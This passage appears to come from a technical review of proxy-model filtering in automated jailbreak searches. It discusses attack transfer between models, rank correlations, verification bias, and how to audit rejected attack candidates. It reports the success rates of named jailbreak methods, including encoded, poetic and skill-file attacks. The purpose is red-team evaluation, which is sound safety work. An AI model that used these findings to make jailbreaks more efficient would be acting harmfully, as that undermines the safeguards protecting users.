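| GPT-4o | 34% | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 50% | 96% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 12% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 10% |
| o1-preview | 10% | 6% |

For 30 of the 50 goals on GPT-4o, the search had apparently found a working prompt other than the one the proxy ranked highest. Sending only the top-ranked prompt cut the number of calls by more than 99% but missed nearly two thirds of the successes. The proxy's ranking may still have been informative, since one call per goal produced over a third as many successes as 240 calls. To set a filter, a tester would need results for intermediate numbers of prompts, such as the ASR for the top ten or fifty.

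The o1-preview result can't be a real effect of sending more prompts, because the full set should include the best prompt. The two-goal difference suggests how much these figures vary from run to run. Averaging the losses from three proxies during the search made a larger difference on o1-preview. With all prompts sent, it raised the ASR to 56%, compared with 30% for the best single proxy. On GPT-4o it lowered the ASR slightly, to 86%.

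### Does ranking beat a random choice?

*Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) uses a proxy-model filter to build a fixed set of 500 jailbreak prompts for comparing many models. The method generates a large pool of prompts with existing attacks, tries each one on four small open models (the proxies), and ranks the prompts by how many of the four they jailbreak. The ranking happens only once and doesn't use any results from the target models.

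Unlike the comparison for PAL, theirs includes a random choice from the same pool. The figures are averages over ten models that played no part in building the set:

| How the 500 prompts were chosen | ASR by attempt | Goals with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 53.1% | 66.7% |
| Most proxies jailbroken | 81.8% | 66.9% |
| Most proxies jailbroken, taking each goal in turn | 73.3% | 85.4% |
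| Best prompt for each goal, then the best of the rest | 80.3% | 81.0% |

Ranking raised the ASR by attempt by almost 29 percentage points, so success on the four proxies helped predict success on other models. But it hardly changed the share of goals with at least one success. The plain ranking favored prompts for easy goals and left out 22.5% of the 200 goals. Selecting prompts for each goal in turn lowered the ASR by attempt somewhat compared with plain ranking, but reached many more goals with the same number of target calls.

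An evolutionary search that evolves prompts for many goals at once could lose goals in the same way if it filters all the children together. A tester can instead give each goal its own share of the *K* places, so that candidates for a difficult goal compete only with one another.

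## When success on one model predicts success on another

A proxy-model filter works only if candidates that do better on the proxy also tend to do better on the target. Most published transfer results don't test this directly. They measure how often attacks found on one model succeed on another, and that rate can be high or low whether or not a filter would be useful.

### Average transfer and ranking

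Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidates succeed on a proxy, and 60 of those 100 also succeed on a target. If 540 of the 900 that failed on the proxy succeed on the target too, the success rate is 60% in both groups, and a tester would do just as well by choosing candidates at random.

On a harder target, only 10 of the 100 candidates that worked on the proxy succeed, along with 9 of the 900 that failed on it. Transfer is poor at 10%, but candidates that worked on the proxy are still ten times as likely to succeed as those that failed. The filter is therefore useful here, even though most of the candidates it passes will fail on the target.

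Average transfer therefore depends largely on how easy the target is to jailbreak, while a filter needs the two models to rank candidates in a similar order. Let $s_P(x)$ be the proxy's score for candidate $x$, and $p_T(x)$ the probability that $x$ succeeds on the target. For two candidates $x$ and $y$ drawn at random, the filter needs

$$\Pr\big(p_T(x) > p_T(y)\ \big|\ s_P(x) > s_P(y)\big) > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

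The closer this probability is to 1, the fewer target calls the tester has to make. Rank correlation is one way to measure this agreement. When each result on the target is either a success or a failure, researchers often use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random candidate that succeeds on the target has a higher proxy score than a random one that fails. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the proxy ranks every success above every failure.

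### Models with similar representations

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, measured ranking across 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and collected ten responses to each of the 10,329 prompts from every model, about two million responses in all. The StrongREJECT judge scored each response from 0 to 1. A prompt's strength on a model is its mean score,

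$$\mu(x) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} J(r_j)$$

where $J(r_j)$ is the judge's score for the *j*-th response. A prompt counts as a success on the target if its best response scores at least 0.5. The AUROC then measures how well strength on one model separates the prompts that succeed on another from those that fail.

They measured the similarity of two models with 10,000 harmless prompts, so that refusals would not affect the result. For each prompt, they took each model's activations at the last token, about 80% of the way through its layers, and listed the 100 other prompts with the closest activations. The similarity score is the number of neighbour pairs that appear in both models' lists, divided by the number that appear in either. If the two models share 50 of every 100 neighbours, their similarity is 50/150, or 0.33.

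Pairs of very similar models always had a high AUROC. AUROC varied widely among pairs with low similarity, and some of those pairs still ranked attacks in much the same order. High similarity is therefore a good reason to trust a proxy, though a less similar model may still work well. Similarity and AUROC were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

A tester can't compute this score for most commercial models, because it requires the target's activations. The AUROC also combines all requests and strategies, which can make a proxy look better than it would be inside an evolutionary search. Suppose a tester tries ten prompts for an easy request and ten for a hard one. On the target, eight of the prompts for the easy request succeed, but only two for the hard one. The proxy scores every prompt for the easy request above every prompt for the hard one, but orders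 the prompts within each request at random. The AUROC is 0.80 over all 20 prompts and 0.5 within each request. A filter that compares candidates for the same goal would get no help from this proxy. (Closely related candidates may be easier to rank than this suggests, as GCQ's one-token edits apparently were.)

Two other choices favour the proxy. Angell and colleagues averaged the AUROC over both directions of transfer, but a filter uses only one. They also tried each prompt ten times on the target. A prompt that works one time in ten has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, but a tester who sends it once will probably see it fail.

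### Making a proxy more like the target

Angell and colleagues also raised similarity deliberately, using the training on harmless answers described earlier. In three pairs of models from different families, they trained the proxy on the target's answers to 52,000 harmless requests, mixed with 5,120 of the proxy's own refusals to preserve its safety training. Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 in one pair, or from about 44 to 59 shared neighbours in every 100, and by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two. The same kind of training within a single family barely changed similarity.

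Transfer was measured by selecting the prompts that were strong on the proxy and averaging their best scores on the target. This average rose with training, both for the 10,329 existing prompts and for new attacks optimised on the trained proxies.

Because the average includes only prompts above a strength threshold, it resembles the success rate after a pass/fail gate. The average may have risen because the models agreed more, or because the added refusals made the proxy harder to jailbreak, so that only the strongest prompts passed. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by training a second proxy on its own harmless answers and the same refusals.

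The harmless requests are unlikely to trigger a provider's abuse detection, but there are 52,000 of them, more than three times the roughly 16,000 calls AutoDAN needed for 200 goals. Training the proxy would save target calls only if the tester reused it for several tests.

### Favourable results from known templates

*Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the highest transfer rates. Its method learns which of 70 known jailbreak templates to use. It starts with equal weights, tries one template on each of about 9,000 harmful queries, and gives more weight to the templates that succeed. This is a bandit algorithm, which learns from tries that each reveal the result of only one option. A tester can learn the weights on a proxy and then use them to choose templates for the target.

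For Gemma-3-27B as the target, they obtained these ASRs on 1,239 new queries with one attempt each:

| Model used for learning | ASR on Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 82% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 87% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 88% |
| Gemma-3-27B itself | 89% |

Learning on a proxy instead of the target lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by one to seven percentage points. The large Llama model was a slightly better proxy than either of the smaller Gemma models, so the proxy didn't need to come from the target's family. Attacks learned on the Llama proxy had ASRs of 83% to 91% across five smaller models, including this target.

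An evolutionary filter has a harder task than the bandit algorithm, which chooses among 70 fixed templates and tries each one about 129 times on average, removing much of the noise from its estimates. The filter has to judge a new candidate, often from a single response. The templates may also have become well known because they worked on many models, in which case they had already been selected for transferring between models.

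Many of the targets were also easy to attack. Across the 15 models in the study, an average of 44% of queries succeeded with no jailbreak, and the best single template raised this to 73%. Gemma-3-27B was both the judge and the target in the table, so any tendency to misjudge its own responses would affect all four rows.

Templates that work well on other models can fail on a particular target. On gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, one of the best templates overall succeeded on only 6% of queries, while a bandit algorithm that learned on gpt-oss-20b itself reached 49%. In a small test on xAI's commercial model Grok, weights learned on Llama-3.1-8B gave an attack success rate of 21%, and Shukla and colleagues found that results varied with the model's settings and the time of day.

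### Low transfer from prompts tuned to one model

Prompts that a search has optimised for one model can do much worse on another. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Red-TTT*, describe an attacker that learns during the attack. It writes eight prompts, receives scores for the target's responses, updates its own weights and writes eight more, up to a total of 120 per goal. For comparison, they ran the same attacker with fixed weights and the same number of attempts. They then replayed the final prompts on models that had played no part in the search. The table gives the ASR by goal on 200 HarmBench goals. Each column heading names the model used in the search, followed by the one used in the replay:

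| Attacker | Llama-3-8B → gpt-4.1-mini | gpt-oss-20b → gpt-4.1-mini | Llama-3-8B → gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 24.5% | 19.0% | 7.5% |
| Learning | 29.0% | 25.5% | 7.5% |

Direct attacks by the learning attacker succeeded on 47.5% to 72% of goals on gpt-oss-20b, depending on the attack method it started from. Those figures use a stricter rule for success than the transfer test, so using the proxy appears to have lowered the success rate by at least 40 points. But the direct attacks could make 120 calls to gpt-oss-20b for each goal, while each replay made one. A single direct attempt, before the attacker had learned anything from the target, succeeded on only 1% to 5% of goals under the stricter rule. Prompts tuned on Llama were therefore perhaps a little better than a first direct attempt.

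Disagreement between judges makes the size of the loss in transfer more uncertain. In one set of direct attacks on gpt-oss-20b, the usual classifier and refusal check counted successes on 47.5% of goals. When Gemini-3-Flash judged the same responses with the same instructions, the figure fell to 7.5%, which matches the transfer rate only by coincidence. Many of the successes that seemed to disappear in transfer may therefore have been scoring errors.

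Prompts tuned on gpt-oss-20b did slightly worse on gpt-4.1-mini than prompts tuned on Llama, even though gpt-oss-20b and gpt-4.1-mini have the same developer. The gap is small enough to be chance.

None of these figures measures whether prompts that do better on Llama-3-8B also tend to do better on gpt-oss-20b, because Hu and colleagues replayed only the final prompt for each goal. A filter that used Llama-3-8B to choose candidates for gpt-oss-20b would pass many prompts that fail, but it could still do better than random selection. Testing this would require also sending gpt-oss-20b a sample of the prompts that did badly on Llama-3-8B.

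### Requirements that fit only one model

*Guiding not Forcing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes poor transfer partly to what a search optimises. Let $F_A$ be the set of prompts that jailbreak model A, and $F_B$ the set that jailbreak model B. Transferable prompts lie in the overlap, $F_A \cap F_B$. A search like GCG covers only part of $F_A$, because it looks for prompts that make model A start its response with particular words. If A tends to start responses that way and B doesn't, much of the search takes place outside the overlap.

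Superfluous constraints are requirements that a response can fail to meet and still be harmful. One is a required opening, which penalises useful answers like a library model's "Saturday: 9 to 5". Another is the exact form of the tokens that follow. Given the same instructions, Llama 2 began its first step in plain text, while Llama 3 put it in bold after a blank line. A search that rewards one model's formatting can therefore select prompts for a difference unrelated to safety.

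The researchers removed these constraints by telling the model what form its answer should take and scoring only the first few tokens. They optimised one text on 20 goals with Llama-3-8B, then tested it on 200 goals and seven other models, all from 2023 and 2024. The table gives the ASR by goal, averaged over three runs:

| Constraints removed | Llama-3-8B | Average of seven targets |
|---|---|---|
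| Neither | 31.5% | 18.4% |
| Exact later tokens only | 25.8% | 14.1% |
| Opening only | 51.0% | 44.8% |
| Both | 85.2% | 50.3% |

Most of the improvement in transfer came from removing the constraint on the opening. Relaxing the later tokens on its own didn't help.

The attack also became much stronger on the proxy, so not all of the increase from 18.4% to 50.3% reflects better agreement between models. The average target ASR was 58% of the proxy's ASR before the constraints were removed and 59% afterward. With Llama-2-7B as the proxy, the ratio rose from 40% to 64%. These ratios are only a rough guide, since some targets were easier to jailbreak than the proxy, but they suggest that removing the constraints improved transfer itself when Llama-2-7B was the proxy and mostly produced a stronger attack with the other proxy.

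Success also varied widely by target. The final text from Llama-3-8B succeeded on 88.2% of goals on Vicuna-7B but 10.7% on Gemma-7B. A text from Llama-2-7B succeeded on 5.2% of goals on Llama-3-8B and 16.7% on GPT-4, so a newer model from the same family can evidently be a worse match than one from another company.

Yang and colleagues' explanation suggests that a filter that scores candidates by the probability of a fixed opening makes an avoidable error, because the score partly reflects how the proxy tends to begin its answers. A tester could instead average over several openings or judge the proxy's full response, although judging full responses takes more compute.

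### The same search on the target and on a proxy

The cleanest way to measure how much attack success is lost by using a proxy is to run the same search with the proxy and directly on the targets. *JailBound*, by Wu and colleagues, does this on a large scale. One experiment optimises attacks separately on each open target. The other is the transfer test described earlier, which uses Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as the fixed proxy. The paper calls the transfer between models "nontrivial", which is a weaker claim than saying that a proxy can replace direct optimisation.

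A fair comparison has to leave out the commercial models, because a search that needs gradients can reach them only through a proxy. The proxy is a Qwen model, and so is the model that generates the starting prompts, a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-14B. If attacks transfer better to other Qwen models, the style of those prompts could be part of the reason.

Wu and colleagues also tried favouring attacks whose score changes little when the search alters them slightly. This raised the average ASR by 5.1 and 4.9 percentage points in two evaluation settings. Such stability might also help an attack work on a different model, but an average ASR can't show whether favouring stable attacks improves the ranking of candidates.

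### A worked example with 47 methods

Ma and colleagues published enough results from RedDarwin, their system for evolving attack programs, to check whether methods rank similarly on different models. They tested 47 methods on the same 50 goals and the same four models, before and after RedDarwin revised them. GPT-OSS-120B would be a poor proxy for the average success rate on GPT-5.6-Luna, since the revised methods succeeded on an average of 52% of goals on the first and only 13% on the second. But the rank correlation between the two models was still 0.58. The nine best methods on GPT-OSS-120B averaged 47% on GPT-5.6-Luna and included the five best there.

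RedDarwin had revised these methods using results from both models, which probably increased the agreement, but the correlation was similar (0.61) for the unrevised methods. Some of that agreement comes from the 20 of 47 unrevised methods that never succeeded on either model. A proxy can save calls by identifying methods like these, even if it can't show which of the others is best.

Ma and colleagues tested 16 methods on three models that RedDarwin hadn't used. They chose the methods, five unrevised and 11 evolved, by their average ASR on the four development models, then ran each one without further changes on 50 new goals. The table gives each method's ASR by goal, with its rank in brackets, for two of the three new models. Tied methods share the average of their ranks.

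| Method | Development ASR | MiniMax M3 | Gemini-3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| RebusTranscr | 100% (1) | 98% (2) | 66% (4) |
| WitnessCollate | 98.5% (2) | 92% (6) | 32% (11) |
| CogHarmSearch | 97% (3) | 98% (2) | 24% (14) |
| BackcastDecode | 96.5% (4.5) | 96% (4) | 26% (13) |
| CensureCite | 96.5% (4.5) | 76% (10) | 12% (16) |
| FlipContext | 96% (6) | 88% (7) | 52% (5.5) |
| CogOverload 2.0 | 95% (7) | 94% (5) | 48% (7.5) |
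| TAP 2.0 | 91.5% (8) | 80% (8) | 80% (2.5) |
| Puzzler 2.0 | 85.5% (9) | 78% (9) | 48% (7.5) |
| RACE 2.0 | 78% (10) | 64% (12) | 84% (1) |
| h4rm3l 2.0 | 75.5% (11) | 98% (2) | 28% (12) |
| AdvTales | 62.5% (12) | 58% (13) | 14% (15) |
| Puzzler | 54% (13) | 16% (16) | 46% (9) |
| LASH | 47% (14) | 66% (11) | 80% (2.5) |
| Crescendo | 45.5% (15) | 36% (14) | 52% (5.5) |
| CIA | 42% (16) | 22% (15) | 38% (10) |

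The squared differences between each method's two ranks total 159.5 for MiniMax and 814 for Gemini. With 16 methods, Spearman's formula gives

$$\rho_{\text{MiniMax}} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 159.5}{16 \times (16^2-1)} \approx 0.77, \qquad \rho_{\text{Gemini}} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 814}{16 \times (16^2-1)} \approx -0.20$$

A tester who could try only three methods would pick RebusTranscr, WitnessCollate and CogHarmSearch. These averaged 96% on MiniMax, compared with 72.5% for all 16 methods, but 41% on Gemini, slightly below the 46% expected from a random choice. The three best methods on Gemini ranked eighth, tenth and fourteenth in development, so a filter would probably have discarded them.

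This failure doesn't show in the average results. Across the three new models, the evolved methods averaged 64.6% and the unrevised ones 37.5%, which suggests that the gains from evolution carried over. On Gemini alone, however, the evolved methods averaged 45.5% and the unrevised ones 46%, so all of the improvement came from MiniMax and GLM-5.3-Flash.

### How far to trust the two correlations

Both correlations are imprecise because they are based on only 16 methods. The rough 95% intervals are 0.4 to 0.9 for MiniMax and −0.6 to 0.3 for Gemini. The development ranking probably wasn't useful for predicting success on Gemini, but the data don't establish that higher-ranked methods tended to do worse there.

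Ma and colleagues' choice of methods also affects the result. Seven of the 16 have development ASRs between 95% and 100%, so a few more or fewer successes can change their order. The high correlation for MiniMax also comes largely from the gap between unrevised and evolved methods. Among the 11 evolved methods, it falls to 0.38, while Gemini's is −0.30. An evolutionary filter chooses among candidates that have already survived selection, so its task is closer to ranking those 11 than all 16.

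The new goals could also have changed the order, even if the models had stayed the same. The four development models provide a check on this, because the researchers ran the 16 methods on the new goals there too. Each figure below is the rank correlation between the average development ASR and the ASR on the new goals:

| Model | Used in development | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | Yes | 0.89 |
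| Qwen3.7-Flash | Yes | 0.88 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Yes | 0.87 |
| MiniMax M3 | No | 0.77 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | No | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Yes | 0.31 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | No | −0.20 |

The order hardly changed on three of the development models, but it changed a lot on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, even though RedDarwin had used that model throughout. WitnessCollate, for example, fell from 100% on the development goals to 44% on the new ones. A low correlation on a new model therefore isn't always caused by the model, and a tester who checks a proxy on one set of goals can't assume the result holds for another.

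A few calls to the target can make up for a poor ranking. Ma and colleagues also gave a coding agent the full collection of methods and let it choose and adapt them based on the target's responses. With at most ten calls per goal, the agent succeeded on 80% of the 50 goals on Gemini-3.8-Flash. RACE 2.0 alone reached 84%, although its development ranking gave no reason to try it first. It works through a conversation, so it may also use several calls per goal.

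## Errors a proxy filter makes and how to measure them

A filter that kept only the top three methods in RedDarwin's development ranking would have discarded RACE 2.0, the best of the 16 methods on Gemini-3.8-Flash. The mistake is visible only because Ma and colleagues ran all of them on Gemini. In an ordinary filtered test, nobody runs the rejected candidates on the target, so the tester has to estimate how many would have worked.

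### The filter as a diagnostic test

Testers can measure a proxy filter's errors with the measures doctors use for screening tests. A cheap screening test determines who gets an expensive or invasive examination, just as a trial on the proxy determines which candidates get a trial on the target. A candidate that would succeed on the target corresponds to a patient with the disease.

Suppose a search produces 1,000 candidates, and 100 of them would succeed on the target. The filter passes 200, of which 60 succeed:

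| | Would succeed on the target | Would fail on the target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter passes | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Filter rejects | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The 140 are false passes and the 40 are false rejections. Three rates describe the filter:

- Sensitivity is the share of working candidates that the filter passes, here 60 of 100, or 60%.
- Specificity is the share of failing candidates that it rejects, here 760 of 900, or 84%.
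- Precision is the share of passed candidates that work, here 60 of 200, or 30%.

This filter is useful. With 200 calls to the target, the tester finds 60 working attacks, compared with about 20 if the candidates were chosen at random. However, the filter also discards 40% of the working attacks.

A filter's precision, like a judge's, drops when fewer candidates succeed. On a harder target where only 10 of the 1,000 candidates would succeed, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a precision of about 4%. A tester therefore can't assume that a filter's precision on one target will hold on another.

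In a real test, only the top row of the table is known. That row gives the precision, but sensitivity also depends on the 40 missed attacks, and specificity on the 760 correct rejections. If the tester has tried none of the 800 rejects, the number of missed attacks could be anywhere from 0 to 800, and the sensitivity anywhere from 7% to 100%.

### Why false rejections go unnoticed

A false pass uses one call to the target and one judgement, and the result corrects the error immediately. A false rejection produces no response and no verdict, so the tester can't tell from the records whether a discarded attack would have worked.

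This makes it easy to tune a filter in the wrong direction. Suppose the tester raises the threshold until the filter passes only 50 candidates, of which 30 succeed. Precision doubles to 60%, and each success takes fewer than two target calls instead of more than three. The filter now misses 70 working attacks instead of 40, even though both of those measures improved.

*MobileProbe* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a low filter threshold to avoid rejecting attacks that would work. The system evolves prompt injections against agents that operate phone apps, and each trial means running the agent through a long task. Before any trial, a language model rates how well the injected text fits the app's content, and a vision model rates how well it matches the app's appearance. The system discards only candidates with a low combined score. Because these ratings measure plausibility rather than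 success on a proxy agent, the filter could still reject text that looks out of place but that the agent would obey.

Jin and colleagues criticise older benchmarks for recording an agent as safe when it never opened the page containing the injection and so was never exposed to the attack. Testers who use a filter make the same error if they count rejected candidates as failed attacks.

### Verification bias

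In medicine, the resulting distortion is called verification bias. It occurs when people who test positive are more likely to get the definitive examination than those who test negative. Alonzo (2014), in *Verification Bias*, traces the idea to papers by Ransohoff and Feinstein in 1978 and by Begg and Greenes in 1983.

Alonzo's example also has 1,000 subjects, of whom 100 have the disease. The screening test detects 80 of them and wrongly flags 90 healthy people. Researchers then examine everyone who tested positive but only 10% of those who tested negative, which finds 2 of the 20 missed cases. If they use only the people they examined, they calculate a sensitivity of 80/82, or 98%, instead of the true 80%, and a specificity of 47% instead of 90%. Precision is still correct because it depends only on people who tested positive, and the researchers examined all of them.

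A tester who tries none of the rejected candidates gets an even more misleading result. The filter's sensitivity appears to be 100%, because only candidates that passed the filter could be among the 60 known successes.

Begg and Greenes showed how to correct the estimate if researchers examine some of the people who tested negative. Let $n_1$ be the number of candidates the filter passes and $n_0$ the number it rejects. Let $p_1$ and $p_0$ be the success rates among the candidates tried from each group. Then

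$$\text{estimated sensitivity} = \frac{n_1p_1}{n_1p_1 + n_0p_0}$$

Suppose the tester tries 60 of the 800 rejects and three succeed, so that $p_0$ is 5%. The formula scales this up to 40 missed attacks among all 800 rejects and gives the correct sensitivity of 60/100, or 60%. Without the correction, the tester would calculate 60/63, or 95%.

The correction can be very large. Alonzo applies it to a study of 487 emergency patients with chest pain, whom doctors tested for heart disease with an ultrasound stress test. The doctors checked the diagnosis for 62.5% of patients who tested positive and 6.9% of those who tested negative. The correction lowered the estimated sensitivity from 74% to 24%.

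The formula assumes that, within each group, the choice of whom to examine does not depend on who is ill. Doctors break this assumption if they examine the patients who look sickest despite a negative test, as does a tester who picks the rejects that look most promising. The tester can avoid the problem by drawing the rejects at random.

Prostate screening shows how many cases a threshold can miss. Doctors usually recommend a biopsy only when a blood marker exceeds a level such as 4 nanograms per millilitre, as Cronin and Vickers (2008) describe in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. When doctors in a large prevention trial took biopsies from 2,950 men who had never exceeded that level, they found cancer in 15%.

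### Attacks that a small proxy can't decode

A proxy's false rejections tend to be systematic, because a model that can't process one kind of prompt will reject nearly every candidate of that kind. The 60 attacks that the tester found are therefore probably not a fair sample of all 100, and repairs based on them may stop fewer of the other 40 than they would if the false rejections were random.

Suppose someone asks the library model for its opening hours with every word spelled backwards. A large target model works out the question and answers it, but a small proxy can't and replies with nonsense. The judge correctly records a failure on the proxy, but the proxy failed because it couldn't decode the question, which the target can do.

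EvoJail's ban on letter-level encodings has a similar effect, although EvoJail uses no proxy filter and scores its candidates on the target itself. Hong and colleagues banned these encodings because small models interpret them poorly, which makes the attacks less effective. The search therefore can't show whether a target is vulnerable to them, and a stronger target might well be.

This limitation applies to at least one of EvoJail's targets. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct can't decode Base64, a common way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The researchers therefore left it out of their Base64 test. About 21% of the larger Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's responses to Base64 prompts scored above the study's threshold for harm. A tester who used the Llama model as a proxy for the Qwen model would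 probably have rejected all of these prompts.

The gap also exists among recent commercial models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, put multiple-choice science questions into 28 jailbreak formats, 19 of which use ciphers, and measured how much accuracy Anthropic's Claude models lost. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% at its highest reasoning setting. The researchers also read transcripts from three models and found that Opus 4.5 could decode ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't.

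The size of the gap depends on the format. For formats based on role-play or injected instructions, the loss dropped sharply from Haiku 4.5 to Sonnet 4, the next model up, and stayed below 10% for stronger models. For complex ciphers, the loss shrank more gradually. A mid-sized proxy might therefore handle role-play about as well as a large target but still reject many encoded prompts that the target could decode.

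Figurative language may cause the same problem. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 1,200 standard harmful requests as verse and tried each once on 25 models. GPT-5 gave unsafe responses to 6.1% of the poems, GPT-5-mini to 3.7% and GPT-5-nano to 1.5%. The researchers suggest that small models may fail to recover the request from the metaphors, or may refuse whenever an input is unusual. They tested neither explanation, but a proxy filter would reject the poem in both cases.

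These success rates limit how good a pass/fail gate can be, even without results for individual prompts. If a share $q$ of candidates succeeds on the proxy and a share $p$ on the target, then

$$\text{sensitivity} \le \frac{q}{p}, \qquad \text{precision} \le \frac{p}{q}$$

If GPT-5-nano is used as a gate for GPT-5, sensitivity could be at most 1.5/6.1, or about 24%, even if every poem that worked on the small model also worked on the large one. A ranking filter could do better because it doesn't require the proxy to comply.

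Attacks that depend on reasoning show a similar pattern. *Turning Logic Against Itself* (January 2025) describes an attack that has the model reason about contrasting questions. The paper reports that larger models in the same family were more vulnerable, by an average of about 8 to 12 percentage points depending on the set of requests. The researchers attribute this to larger models following instructions better.

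*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) predicts attack success from the gap in benchmark scores between the target and the model that writes the attacks. The proxy plays a different role, so this result can't be used to estimate a filter's sensitivity from the benchmark scores of the proxy and the target.

A more direct check is to give the proxy harmless questions in each format the search uses. If it can't answer questions about library hours when they are written backwards, its rejection of other backwards prompts is uninformative. The tester can then exempt that format from the filter and send some of those candidates straight to the target. The check takes only a few extra proxy runs, but each exempted candidate sent to the target uses a target call.

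### Differences in refusal training

Small models aren't always harder to jailbreak. On the same 1,200 poems, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b gave unsafe responses to 23.3%, compared with 8.9% for the larger gpt-oss-120b. If the smaller model were used as a filter for the larger one, precision could be at most 38%, while sensitivity could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) found a difference in the same direction across several model families. Even after the researchers counted every incoherent response as a failure, attacks succeeded about 40% of the time on small models, excluding the Phi family, and 16% on large ones. Size may not explain the whole difference, because the large models were also newer or better aligned, and the researchers ran the small models locally in a compressed 4-bit form but used hosted versions of the large ones. Testers often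 compress a local proxy in the same way, and a compressed model may refuse differently from the original.

Testing on the target catches false passes but not false rejections, so a tester who can make the extra calls should generally prefer a proxy that is easier to jailbreak than the target. But a proxy that is easy to jailbreak overall can still resist attacks that work on the target. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared several families of attack on seven models. On Phi-4-14B, the only family that succeeded more than 32% of the time was obfuscation, which disguises the text of a request. With Phi-4-14B as the proxy, most of the attacks that passed would probably be obfuscated, even if the target were equally vulnerable to other kinds.

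That study also shows that a poor judge can make two models look more different than they are. A rule-based judge put the overall attack success rate at 16.8% on Llama-3-8B and 40.8% on Llama-3.1-8B. With a judge that assessed the content of the responses, the rates were 17.2% and 18.4%. A tester who used the first judge to compare proxy and target would have blamed the filter for the judge's errors.

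The same small mutation can affect two models very differently. *Poisoned Skills* (2026) planted jailbreaks in the instruction files that AI agents read, then changed the wording to phonetic spellings. The attack success rate rose by 0.4 percentage points on Gemma but fell by 31.5 points on Llama, 22.6 on Mistral and 21.1 on Phi-4. If Gemma were the target and Llama the proxy, the filter would tend to discard children with phonetic spellings, even though they worked about as well on the target as their parents.

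### When all the missed attacks are of one kind

Return to the 1,000 candidates and suppose that 900 are in plain language and 100 are encoded. The proxy can't decode the encoded prompts, so the filter rejects all of them:

| Type | Candidates | Would succeed on the target | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language | 900 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Encoded | 100 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The overall sensitivity is still 60%, but it is 100% for plain language and zero for encoded prompts.

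The developers use the 60 successful prompts to repair the model, and the repair stops all of them without affecting the encoded prompts. The tester then runs the same candidates through the same filter, which passes the same 200, and none succeed. Although 40 of the 1,000 candidates still work, the repair looks complete because the ASR by attempt drops from 30% to zero. Without the filter, the ASR would have dropped from 10% to 4%.

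Because the filter's sensitivity to the remaining attacks is zero, the tester could repeat the filtered test many times, or generate thousands of new candidates, and still get the same reassuring result. To detect the problem, the tester has to send some of the rejected candidates to the target.

### Testing every reject

The most thorough audit sends every rejected prompt to the target. Sabbaghi and colleagues effectively did this by sending every prompt, not just the proxy's best for each goal. With Llama-2-7B as the proxy, their results on GPT-4o imply a per-goal sensitivity of 34/94, or 36%, if the full set succeeded on every goal that the best prompts did.

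Sabbaghi and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other proxies, both trained to resist attacks. When they sent every prompt, success on GPT-4o rose from 28% to 78% of goals with a version of Llama 3 as the proxy, and from 42% to 90% with R2D2. These figures imply sensitivities of 36% and 47%, so choosing a different proxy didn't solve the problem.

A filter that passes as few as one prompt in 240 is very strict, and one that passes a fifth of its candidates should miss fewer goals. Testing every rejected prompt on the target would show what the filter missed, but it would use up all the target calls the filter saved. Testing a random sample of the rejects takes far fewer calls.

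### Testing a random sample of rejects

If a share $p$ of the rejects would work, the chance that $m$ random trials miss all of them is

$$(1-p)^m$$

In the worked table, 5% of the rejected attacks would work. If the tester tries 60 of them, the chance that none works is $0.95^{60}$, or about 0.046, so an audit of this size would probably show that the filter was discarding working attacks. The audit raises the number of target calls from 200 to 260. The tester can expect about three successes, probably of a kind the filter tends to reject.

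The same formula shows what a tester can conclude from an audit that finds nothing. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which finding nothing would have a probability of only 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/m}$$

For 60 trials this is 4.9%. A common shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of trials, which gives 5%. The table applies the limit to the 800 rejects, given that the filter has already found 60 attacks:

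| Rejects tried, none successful | Total target calls | Upper limit on share that work | Missed attacks, at most | Sensitivity, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 260 | 4.9% | 39 | 61% |
| 150 | 350 | 2.0% | 16 | 79% |
| 300 | 500 | 1.0% | 8 | 88% |

(The limits are slightly too cautious, because the formula ignores the fact that the pool contains only 800 rejects.)

Finding nothing in 60 trials is weak evidence of high sensitivity, because the lower limit is only 61%. That is about the sensitivity of the original filter, which missed 40 of 100 attacks. To show that sensitivity is at least 88%, the tester needs 500 target calls in total, half as many as a test with no filter.

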